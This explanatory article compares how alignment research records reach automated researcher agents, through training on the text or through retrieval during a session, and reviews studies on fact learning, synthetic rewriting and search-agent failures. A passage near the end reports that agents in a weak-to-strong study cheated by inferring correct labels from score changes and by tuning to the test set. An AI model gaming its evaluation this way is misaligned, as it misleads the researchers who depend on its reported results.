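# Retrieval or training data: how research records reach automated alignment researchers

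## By what two routes does a research record reach an automated researcher?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In 2026 AI agents carry out part of this research, and like human researchers they rely on earlier written work. A research record is a written account of a result, a failed approach or an open question, and may be a paper, forum post, experiment log or database entry. It can reach an agent through training or retrieval. In training, a developer trains a model on the record's text, which changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. In retrieval, the agent or its operator finds the record and gives it to the model while the model works, without changing the weights. The difference affects practical decisions, such as whether a laboratory should add its failed experiments to a training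 set or build a database that agents can search.

### What an automated researcher does

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments. It consists of a language model and the tools it can operate, such as a web search or a machine on which to run code. The name comes from two 2026 studies at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weak one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). In both studies, people defined the problem and the score, and the agents mostly chose the methods. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a more closely supervised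 arrangement. The company says it has an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, though people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

### Weights, context and the cutoff

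A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The predictions depend on the weights, of which a model has billions. During training, the model predicts each next token of a passage, and an algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the real text more probable. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, write the basic step as

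$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla J(\theta_k)$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the weights after $k$ steps, $J$ for the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts), $\nabla J$ for the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

Developers train language models in stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text. For Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers published the data for every stage, the pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Midtraining follows, with 100 billion. Liu and colleagues note that "midtraining" has no standard definition; they use it for an intermediate phase whose data is more specialised than the pretraining data but still mixed with general text. Fine-tuning comes last, and trains the model on examples of the behaviour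 its developers want. Developers often group it with reinforcement learning (training by reward) as post-training, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the total for that stage at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family. Alignment researchers also use a form of fine-tuning called synthetic document fine-tuning, in which they generate many documents that treat a chosen claim as true and train the model on them so that it acts on the claim.

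Trained knowledge is what a model can state or use from training, without being shown it. A trained prior is a tendency to expect certain answers, or to prefer certain methods, before reading any document. Neither can reflect anything published after the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the model's training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September, a gap of more than two months. The agents in the August study ran on Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data ends in January 2026 according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, so they could learn of the April study only from a document.

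Context is the text a model can read while it produces an answer, including the user's instructions, any retrieved documents and the model's own notes. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context limit of one million tokens for the models it compares. Retrieval means finding a document and putting it into the context. A widespread form is retrieval-augmented generation, which Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, describe as grounding a model's output in outside sources, such as papers, code repositories and experiment logs, at the moment of use. They warn that it does not ensure that the sources are correct or that the model represents them faithfully. They also distinguish between research ideas that a model generates from its internal knowledge and ideas that start from outside signals such as retrieved literature. This is roughly the distinction between the two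 routes, although many systems combine them.

### One record on the training route

In a hypothetical example, a researcher writes a blog post of about 1,000 tokens reporting that method M reduced sycophancy (the habit of giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth) in model A but failed in model B. A developer later trains a model on a corpus prepared the way the Olmo team prepared theirs.

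The post first has to be in the crawl. The Olmo team drew its web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, and took nothing later than 31 December 2024. Papers came mostly through a separate crawl of academic PDFs, which followed websites' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. These crawls would have missed a finding in a private log or behind a subscription.

Next, the team filtered its 252.6 billion web documents, removing 84.6% of them with simple rules about length, symbols, repetition and language. These rules don't assess research value, so they might remove a terse post made up largely of code and figures. The team also discarded any PDF that was more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, so it would probably have discarded an appendix consisting mainly of M's scores on A and B. It then removed duplicates, which cut the web collection from 38.7 billion documents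 to 9.7 billion. Among near-identical copies, it kept the one with the latest crawl date.

Whatever survives goes into a mix. Classifiers sorted the web pages by topic and estimated quality, and the team set how often each group would appear. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-rated 40% of pages on a topic are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. The team also gave science and software a larger share of the mix than they have on the web, which would favour a post about method M. Even so, one copy of the post would make up about one part in six billion of the 5.93 trillion tokens, and seven copies about one part in 850 million.

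Training then updates the model's weights in steps. Liu and colleagues trained small models on 128 billion tokens in about 61,000 steps, or roughly 2.1 million tokens a step. At that rate, our post would supply about one two-thousandth of the text in only one of those steps. The Olmo team concluded from proportions of this kind that small but valuable sources may have no effect in pretraining and are better kept for midtraining. In a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, the post's share of the text would be about sixty times as large as in pretraining.

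Training on the post changes many of the model's weights, and those changes mix with the ones from everything else in the corpus about M, sycophancy and the two models. The model keeps no copy of the post that it could open or cite. If the corpus repeats the finding often enough, the model may be able to state all of it. But it may retain only that M is associated with reduced sycophancy and lose the failure in B, which is the half that would save the next researcher some time. Whatever the model retains is available in every later session without anyone having to look it up.

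### The same record on the retrieval route

To be retrieved, the post must be in an index, a searchable catalogue of documents. A web search engine, a paper database or a forum shared by a team of agents can provide one. An agent assigned to reduce sycophancy in model B might search for "training methods that reduce sycophancy". The search tool compares this query with the indexed documents and returns a ranked list, from which the agent opens a few. The agent may miss the post because the words in its query don't match it, because the tool ranks it fortieth, or because the agent stops after three results.

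If the agent opens the post, the exact wording enters the context, including the failure in B, and can affect every token the model produces from then on. The agent can copy a figure, check the date or cite the page in its own write-up. A thousand-token post fills a thousandth of a one-million-token context. This fraction shows how much less text the post competes with once it is open, though it doesn't measure the post's influence.

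Reading a post during a session doesn't change the model's weights, so the next session starts without it unless the agent saved a note. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each round of work was a fresh session, and a memory file carried forward what the agent had tried and how it had scored. Other agents had also written a shared survey of the literature in advance. An agent might therefore see only another agent's summary of a record, and would miss whatever the summary left out unless it read the original.

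### Four things a record can change

The record's effect on what a model can state is the easiest to test. When asked whether method M works in model B, a model that has retained or just read the record should answer that M failed.

Inference also requires combining records. If another document mentions that a third model, C, is a lightly modified copy of B, an agent that can reason from both records will expect M to fail in C, even though this isn't written anywhere. It might also look for what A has that B lacks. An agent that could recite findings but never combine them would be of little use, as would a human researcher with the same limitation.

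Whether a model's belief holds up under challenge is a separate question. "Belief" here means how firmly a model keeps to a claim in its answers and actions, and need not imply inner conviction. The challenge may come from a user who insists that M works well in B, or from a knowledge conflict, in which a document in context contradicts the model's trained knowledge. For example, a model that learned of the failure in training may read a mistaken report of success, or a model that learned only of the success may read about the failure and disregard it.

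A model's trained prior can also affect what it chooses to investigate. Given an open-ended instruction to reduce sycophancy in B, an agent might try M, avoid it, or run an experiment to find out why B resisted it. This choice also affects retrieval, since an agent with no inclination to consider M will not search for it and will never see the record that could correct its prior.

Researchers often measure such choices by idea diversity, meaning how widely a set of proposed methods is spread over different families of method. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits:

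$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of proposals that belong to family $i$. If every agent proposes the same kind of method, $H$ is zero. An even spread over eleven families, the number that Wen and colleagues used, gives about 3.46 bits, while a split of 98% to 2% between two families gives about 0.14. The lopsided example is realistic: 98% of the methods that the August agents proposed against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following work published in 2023. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. But the agents' model had very probably trained on that literature, and the agents then read a survey of it, so the figure alone cannot say which route was responsible.

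These effects do not always occur together. An agent may correctly state that M failed in B and still spend its first hours of computing time on M in B. Showing that a route teaches a model to recite a finding is therefore weak evidence of how the model will use it.

### Where the routes meet

An agent may receive the same text by both routes if that text is public and older than the cutoff. A clean comparison needs material the model cannot already have learned, either records newer than the cutoff or invented facts. Few experiments have given a model the same genuine research record by both routes. Much of the available evidence comes from stand-ins, such as invented facts or software documentation, and how well it applies to a finding like the one about M depends on how closely the stand-in resembles that finding.

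Automated researchers also write records. Agents in both Anthropic studies posted their results where their peers could read them during the same run. Wen and colleagues propose also using the logs as training data for future AARs. An entry on M's failure could then influence a fellow agent this week and, some months later, change the weights of that agent's successor. If a bug in the code caused the failure, the fellow agent can open the entry and check, but the successor may just be disinclined to try M and have no entry to check. Text written by models is already commonly used in training. Anthropic (2026) lists synthetic data generated by other models among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

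In the early 2020s, when language models could help with prose and code but could not run a research project, some people in the AI safety community urged alignment researchers to record their work for training future models. Published papers and posts were easy to gather, and a dataset of them already existed, but they showed little about how researchers got from a first idea to a result. These people therefore proposed collecting document edit histories, screen recordings, keystrokes, recorded meetings and spoken commentary. By one estimate, commentary alone would have added 10 to 20% to working time, and constant recording raised worries about privacy and security. The plan relied on the training route, because models were meant to imitate how researchers work. AARs have since removed much of the burden, because they log their dead ends by default.

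## What must happen for a record to be learned in training?

A language model can seldom answer questions about a fact that appears only once in its training corpus. It usually needs to be trained on the fact many times, in different wordings. Each of these times is an exposure, and researchers count exposures per fact. A corpus that states a finding in 300 places therefore gives 300 exposures in one pass. Training on a single blog post 300 times gives the same count but is much less effective.

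The controlled evidence comes from short stories, encyclopedia passages and text about invented people rather than research records. This material is simpler than a finding about when a training method fails, so the numbers below probably overstate how easily a model would learn research records.

### Storage and extraction

A model has stored a fact if its weights hold enough to reproduce the text that stated it. Extracting the fact is harder, because the model must produce it when asked in another form. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) distinguished storage from extraction using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. In the basic version, each person had one biography of six sentences in a fixed order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned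 them on questions and answers about half the people, and then asked them about the other half.

The models had memorised the text. Partway through a biography, they predicted the first token of the next attribute with over 99% accuracy. Yet they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and more than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name in the biographies. A model more than five times larger, which saw every biography 1,350 times, also failed.

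To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each attribute off the model's internal state at successive points in the text. The classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had associated the employer with the preceding sentences and hardly at all with the person, so a question containing only the person's name didn't give it enough information to recall the employer.

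This was fixed by training on five versions of each biography with new wording and a new sentence order, which raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%. New wording in the old order reached only 41%, while five reorderings of unchanged sentences reached 70%. This is a concern for databases of research results, which tend to have uniform entries. If every entry lists the method, date, dataset, model and outcome in the same order, a model may learn to complete an entry but be unable to answer a question about whether the method worked.

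Recent work has confirmed the effect in models that already have general knowledge. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, using either one statement repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples. They graded each answer both leniently, accepting any answer that contained the fact, and strictly, requiring the conclusion that the question asked for. After repetition, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state a fact they couldn't use. After varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. More repetition didn't consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that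 models used trained facts better when rephrasings and reversals were added to the training data.

A rare record can benefit somewhat from variety in how other records are written. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, accuracy rose for the others too. But the model was still trained on those other biographies many times. Training on well-known findings may therefore teach a model how to extract a rare one, but storing the rare one still takes repeated exposure to it.

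### How many exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store. They counted knowledge in bits, one bit being the answer to an even yes-or-no question, and divided by the number of parameters (weights):

$$R = \frac{\text{bits of knowledge the model has stored}}{\text{number of parameters}}$$

With 1,000 exposures per fact, $R$ reached about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes and designs. With 100 exposures, it reached about 1. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

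The figures describe models filled to capacity, so they do not imply that every fact needs 1,000 exposures. A model with spare capacity can store a fact after 100 exposures, provided that the rest of the corpus does not interfere.

In practice, the rest of the corpus does interfere with learning. Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training text biographies of other people, so many that each appeared less than once on average. The model's capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold when it saw each of them 100 times, but only 1.3-fold at 1,000 exposures. Filler that repeated the same few facts did no harm. A web crawl contains many details that appear only once, so it seems closer to the harmful filler. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography cut the twentyfold loss to twofold. A web address at the top of each document might have the same effect, because a model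 can learn which sites are worth remembering.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found a similar range using different invented facts and models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Studies of natural text report slower learning. The paper suggests that this may be partly a counting error, since researchers often count every mention of a person or place, even those that omit the fact being tested.

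Real corpora also show no sharp threshold. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, from early in pretraining onwards. But *LMEnt* (2025), which tested a model with about a billion parameters every 20,000 steps, recorded gains of 8% among facts that appeared one to ten times and losses of 5.2% among facts that appeared over a thousand times. It counted a fact as learned after a single correct answer, so some of the gains may be lucky guesses. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) proposes plotting recall against the number of encounters instead of searching for the moment a fact is learned. That seems the better approach.

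The number also depends on how a developer trains. O'Neill and colleagues needed only 24 examples per fact, but they trained on one fact at a time with nothing else competing for the weights. A post in a web crawl gets no such treatment. (How well such facts survive later training is a separate problem.)

### Rare facts in current models

Larger models recall more, but they still often miss rare facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models 1,400 factual questions graded by obscurity. Some questions were about 345 computer scientists, and the model had to give each person's subfield and one checkable detail, such as a paper or a co-author. On average, models recognised 7% of researchers with fewer than 100 citations, 38% of those with 1,000 to 4,999, and 59% of those with 10,000 or more. Citations explained only about a third of the variation. Researchers associated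 with a widely used tool were recognised far more often than their citations predicted, and those with distinctive names were about twice as likely to be recognised as those with common ones.

To be learned, a fact needs its own mentions in the training data, even if its subject is famous. Thousands of pages mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Among the most prominent institutions and places that Li tested, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year 47% of the time. Among obscure ones, the two figures were close, at 30% and 26%.

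Better training recipes have done little to raise accuracy at a given model size. In Li's data, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy, but newer models were not detectably more accurate than older ones of the same size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

However, *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) found no link between how often a country is mentioned and how much a model relies on its memorised capital in the two largest Qwen3 models tested. Those models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, which may be enough to memorise even the less-discussed capitals. But the experiment estimated frequency from general word counts, and it measured whether models stuck to a memorised answer when the prompt contradicted it. National capitals are also much more common in text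 than an entry in a log of failed experiments. The frequency effect may therefore fade for moderately rare facts but persist for facts published once.

It is less clear whether the strongest models are limited more by storage or by recall. Calderon and others argue for recall in a 2026 paper, which Han and colleagues cite in a study described below. Li's results fit that view for moderately rare facts, where letting a model reason before answering helped most, but the benefit vanished on the rarest questions. A model has probably stored some findings that it can't produce at the first attempt, but reasoning can't recover a finding that it never stored.

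### Rewriting a small corpus

Synthetic continued pretraining can supply exposures to a record that the original training data lacks. A developer has a language model write a much larger body of text from a small set of documents, then resumes pretraining on that text. Synthetic document fine-tuning multiplies documents in much the same way.

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. In their method, EntiGraph, a model lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes new texts about how pairs and triplets from that list relate in the document. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on the new text and asked it four-option questions about the documents without showing it the documents.

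Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2% as the amount of synthetic text grew, with each doubling adding about the same number of points. Training on the original documents alone left the model less accurate than it was before. Plain paraphrasing helped, but its gains grew much more slowly, so the team stopped paraphrasing at 38 million tokens. The model without this training scored 60.4% when a search system supplied relevant passages.

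Rewriting adds no information, so the improvement needs explaining. Yang and colleagues model the source as a web of relations, some of which it states and some of which it only implies. Each round of rewriting may write out one more of the implied relations. Accuracy after $t$ rounds is then roughly

$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of relations that the source states outright, and $C$ depends on how many more a reader could work out from it. The sum divides those additional relations into groups, where $\mu(k)$ is the share in group $k$ and $a_k$ is the chance that one round writes out a given relation from that group. The term $(1-a_k)^t$ is the chance that the relation is still missing after $t$ rounds. Easy relations appear early and hard ones take more rounds, so gains shrink and accuracy levels off. Faithful rewriting will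 not supply the reason for a failure if the research record neither states nor implies it.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scaled four existing recipes, including EntiGraph, to as much as 700 million tokens and found that all of them levelled off below retrieval. The researchers then mixed rewritten documents with an equal amount of synthetic questions and explained answers. Accuracy on the same kind of test kept rising, reaching 67.0%, against 65.3% for retrieval. Focusing each rewrite on a specific question raised it to 68.2%. Questions about unrelated medical documents also helped, which suggests that the questions partly teach the habit of recalling. The 2023 biography experiments had provided some earlier evidence of this, since mixing questions about half the people into pretraining gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half, with only one biography each.

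Larger models need less text. Han and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that, to match retrieval, a model with 1.7 billion parameters needs 813 times as much text as the original, one with 8 billion needs 142 times as much, and one with 14 billion needs 102 times as much. *SPA* (2026) used only seven fixed rewriting prompts and reached 91.3% on a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, almost exactly what the same model scored when given the passages. Models' training data usually already includes Wikipedia, so that test is easier than one on new findings.

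### A registry of 5,000 entries

Suppose alignment researchers set up a public registry of failed approaches. It has 5,000 entries in a standard format, each 300 tokens long and appearing once. The calculation assumes that the registry is crawled and passes the filters, that each entry counts as one fact, and that results from small models and invented facts also hold here. It uses the Olmo 3 mixes described earlier, with 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in midtraining.

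The whole registry is 1.5 million tokens, or about one part in four million of the pretraining mix, and each entry appears once. If the developer gave the registry the highest weight in the Olmo team's example, each entry would appear seven times, in identical words.

| Treatment | Registry text | Share of pretraining | Share of midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1.5 million tokens | 0.000025% | 0.0015% |
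| 100 exposures | 150 million | 0.0025% | 0.15% |
| 142-fold rewriting | 213 million | 0.0036% | 0.21% |
| 1,000 exposures | 1.5 billion | 0.025% | 1.5% |

A model with 7 billion parameters has ample room for the registry, so storage space is not the obstacle. Each of the invented biographies holds about 47.6 bits of knowledge, excluding the name. If a registry entry holds about as much, the whole registry needs some 240,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that takes 120,000 parameters, or less than 0.002% of the model. Even if each parameter held only 1 bit and junk data reduced that capacity twentyfold, the registry would take up less than 0.1%.

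Compute is not much of an obstacle either. Han and colleagues give a rough formula for the compute needed to generate synthetic text and train on it. By that formula, 142-fold rewriting of the registry by a 70-billion-parameter model, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on the result, would take about six hours on one H100 chip at peak speed. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, and training a frontier model would take far more compute. The total would still be trivial beside that of pretraining, so the registry lacks only a developer who decides to do this.

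Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. If 5,000 papers discuss it and one in five states its main effect, that gives 1,000 exposures to the effect in about 1,000 different wordings, before counting tutorials, blog posts and code documentation. A model will learn the main effect very well. But if only three of those papers report that the method failed under some particular condition, the failure gets three exposures, and the many other mentions of the method do little to help the model learn it. The model will probably be able to describe the method fluently without having learned where it fails.

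### What authors and developers control

An author can make a record easy to collect by putting it on an open page that crawlers are allowed to read. An open licence lets other people translate, summarise and adapt the record, and keeps it eligible for corpora restricted to openly licensed text. Developers remove duplicates, so posting the same text on ten sites achieves little. Different accounts of the finding, such as a paper, a forum post, a talk transcript and the notes to a code repository, are more likely to survive deduplication and give the model separate exposures to it.

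The biography experiments also favour wording that repeats the subject's full name where a writer would normally use a pronoun, and that states the important fact close to that name. "Method M failed in model B" is a better training sentence than "it did not work there". Li's finding on personal names suggests giving the method a more distinctive name than "method M", too. Alignment research may also have an advantage over most fields. In a small audit by Li, every machine-learning researcher was recognised by at least 43% of models, even doctoral students with few citations, probably because blogs and social media discuss the field so heavily.

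All this might take a record from one exposure to ten or twenty. Getting to hundreds requires either many other writers or a developer. Only the developer controls filtering, weighting and which sources go into midtraining. Developers already rewrite web text on a large scale. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) lists common forms, such as encyclopedia-style articles, math textbooks and summaries of long documents. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), adding high-quality rewrites to the best tenth of the raw text raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on world-knowledge tests from 51.3% to 54.3%. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) estimates that, for models of one to two billion parameters, rewriting a limited corpus with its method made the corpus worth more than three times as many tokens as simply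 repeating it.

Such programmes aim at general quality, so a registry's maintainers might rewrite the records themselves and publish a version ready for training. It would include varied accounts of each entry, questions with explained answers, and the registry's name in every document. Han and colleagues found that leaving out such source details lowered accuracy. A developer would still have to choose to use that version.

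## What must happen for a record to be found and used during research?

A model may need hundreds of exposures to learn a record in training. Retrieval needs only one copy, but an agent has to find that copy again each time it matters. The agent has to decide to search, write a query, receive a list of candidates from an index and open some of them. A passage in one of the opened records then has to affect the agent's next step.

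*ScholarGym* (2026) divides literature search into planning queries, running them and judging the results. *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) treats accuracy as the chance of retrieving the evidence multiplied by the chance of using it once retrieved. The same reasoning extends to the whole chain:

$$P(\text{used}) = P(S)\,P(R \mid S)\,P(O \mid R)\,P(U \mid O)$$

$S$ means that the agent searches, $R$ that the record appears in its results, $O$ that the agent opens it, and $U$ that the passage affects the agent's next step. $R$ covers both the query and the index because together they determine whether the record appears. If each of the four events had a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the agent would use the record only 41% of the time.

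Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, measured most of this chain. They gave an agent 540 questions, each with a single research paper as its answer, and had it search an index of 3.16 million preprints using short keyword queries.

| Stage | Questions | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent received the question | 540 | |
| Target paper appeared in the results | 476 | 88% |
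| Agent tried to read the target | 191 | 40% |
| Agent then gave the right answer | 125 | 65% |

The agent also answered eight questions correctly without opening the paper, for an overall accuracy of 24.6%. Li and Zhao ran each condition once. They had added the full text of the target papers, but few others, to the index, so the targets were probably easier to find than in an ordinary search.

### Deciding to search, and when to stop

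An agent may not search at all if its training already suggests an answer, and one that does search may give up too soon. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to work out the greenhouse-gas emissions of a product made from argan oil. The agent searched once for the energy used in pressing the oil, found no figure, and stopped looking. The source paper was behind a paywall, so the agent never read its methods or data. It used figures for rapeseed and coconut oil instead, and although it disclosed this, the result scored poorly. An alignment agent could make the same mistake by searching once for method M in model B, finding nothing, and concluding that nobody had tried it.

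Missing an important document can make an agent's answer much worse. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on summarising clinical evidence, where a published review often contains most of what they need. Agents failed in 2.3% of the runs where they read the review and 29.8% of the runs where they never retrieved it. Without the review, their answers mostly understated the evidence. But the agents chose what to read, so the runs that missed the review may also have had harder questions.

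Searching for longer does not seem to help much. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 830 difficult questions. Between 77% and 94% of their searches turned up no new evidence, and about half of what the agents found in their first 25 searches came from the first five. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were roughly two to three times as long as successful ones, probably because an agent that has found nothing useful keeps looking.

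### Queries, and what an index can match

The six agents searched the same documents with the same retrieval model, so the differences in what they found must come from their queries. On average, the weakest agent found 52% of the documents that contained the answers, and the strongest found 79%. On the 366 questions where only some agents found such a document, those that did answered correctly 74% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

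Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe a failure on one of these queries, which asked for a state's official bird and gave as one clue that the state bordered a region of a neighbouring country. The agent GLM 5.1 took this to mean the state could be outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and interpreted every later clue to fit. The correct answer was Idaho's mountain bluebird. Another agent, Kimi K2.6, found it by testing one American state after another, with almost the same number of searches.

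The form of the query also affects whether a record is found. When Li and Zhao told their agent to paste in the whole question every time, the target paper appeared in the results for only 38% of questions, compared with 88% with short keyword queries.

Even a well-written query can fail, because most indexes rank documents by how closely their words or meaning resemble the query. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 207 computer science projects, whose lead authors identified earlier papers that had advanced their work or could have. Retrieval systems then received each project's initial research question and searched a collection of 191,000 papers for work that already existed when the project began.

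The best system placed 48% of the useful papers in its top 20. An agent that could query such a system repeatedly did slightly worse, at 42%. That agent ran on an older model, which the researchers chose because its training data ended before any of the projects' papers appeared. An agent running on the recent Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data may have included the finished papers, reached only 51%.

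The useful papers were no more similar to the research question than related papers that the authors had rejected. This is a problem for alignment research, where an explanation may come from a different subfield. A log about how model B represents its users might explain why method M fails on that model without mentioning sycophancy, so a search for sycophancy would probably rank it low.

Searches for a topic's established literature also miss many papers. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent found 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited. In a later test, the best of three newer agents found 25.1%, and the improvement came mainly from listing more papers. Citation links can also lead to a document that shares few words with the query, and Kong and colleagues list several systems that follow them. But a failed experiment that nobody has cited has no incoming links. When a search misses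 a paper, the agent gets a list of other papers and no error message, and Kong and colleagues warn that the omission silently affects later stages of research.

### Choosing what to open

Li and Zhao's agent missed target papers most often by seeing them in the results but not opening them. Even among the 175 targets that first appeared in the top five results, the agent never tried to read 83. In 277 runs, the agent saw the target, never opened it and answered wrongly. Some of these runs ended too early, as 167 had reached a limit on tokens or turns.

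Forcing the agent to read more did not make it more accurate when Li and Zhao tried it. Their rule blocked the agent from searching again or answering until it had tried to read one of the new results. If the agent didn't choose one, the system opened the highest-ranked unread paper. Reading attempts rose by 27%, but the number of questions on which the agent opened the target rose only from 191 to 199, and accuracy stayed at 24.6%. The 1,720 forced readings reached the target on just 22 questions. To benefit from reading more, the agent would have to recognise the relevant paper from its title and a short excerpt.

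A mistaken belief may make it harder for an agent to find and use a record. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave agents a wrong hint before they searched. An agent using the model Qwen3.5 adopted the hinted answer in ten runs. Its search results included the page that would have corrected it in eight of those runs, but it opened the page in only three. Retrieving a correction therefore did not ensure that the agent read it, though ten runs are too few for a reliable rate, and the agent may have seen relevant text in previews or other documents.

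### Using the passage in a long context

An agent can have the right document and still get the answer wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that this accounted for between 36% and 52% of errors, depending on the agent. Some of these errors were only differences in formatting. To test reading separately from searching, they gave the relevant documents directly to GPT-4o, an older model, which answered 87% of the questions correctly.

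In a real search, the relevant passage is surrounded by a lot of other text. In the same six-agent comparison, excerpts from search results took up 66% to 85% of the context, while documents the agents had opened took up 2% to 16%. An agent that opens the post about method M may therefore have to find one sentence among excerpts from thirty earlier searches.

Models generally get worse at such tasks as the context grows. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to one million tokens. It averaged each model's scores across lengths up to 128,000 tokens, then across lengths up to a million. Including the longer inputs lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the April AARs, had the smallest drop, at 8.5%.

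The decline also depends on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding specified passages fell from 85 to 50, while its score for learning from examples in the context stayed around 98. A model that can accept one million tokens of text therefore may not reliably find a particular result in that text.

Accuracy can fall at much shorter lengths. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median drop in accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was 10.4 percentage points across 26 models, though one model showed no decline. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things that were not in the documents. An agent with this problem might report a result for method M that appears in none of its sources.

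A record's position in the context also affects whether a model uses it. Earlier language models made least use of evidence near the middle of a long context, and *General Decision Models* (2026) found the same pattern in two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, in contexts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Newer models will probably have less of this problem. For now, it seems sensible to keep the context short and put important records away from the middle.

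### How the April agents shared their findings

The two Anthropic studies show how these problems arise in alignment research itself. Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supplies the training labels for a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had about half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

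$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained with weak supervision} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Each term is an accuracy on test data. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They had code for training models, working versions of earlier methods, and tools for submitting predictions, exchanging code and sharing findings on a forum. Nobody prescribed a workflow. A team whose agents each started with a different assigned broad research direction improved faster and finished higher than a team given no directions.

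Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. This result should be treated with some caution because the agents could submit as often as they liked, which allowed them to tune their methods to the test set. They also found ways to cheat, such as working out correct labels from changes in the score. When the researchers tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, the improvement was within the noise.

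During development, Wen and colleagues compared three ways for agents to share findings. The first was a database that agents searched by keyword. The second was a remote search tool meant to support deeper exploration, but the agents still sent it short, keyword-like queries. The third, which worked best, copied every finding into each agent's sandbox as files. Agents could browse the files and discover things they would not have known to ask for.

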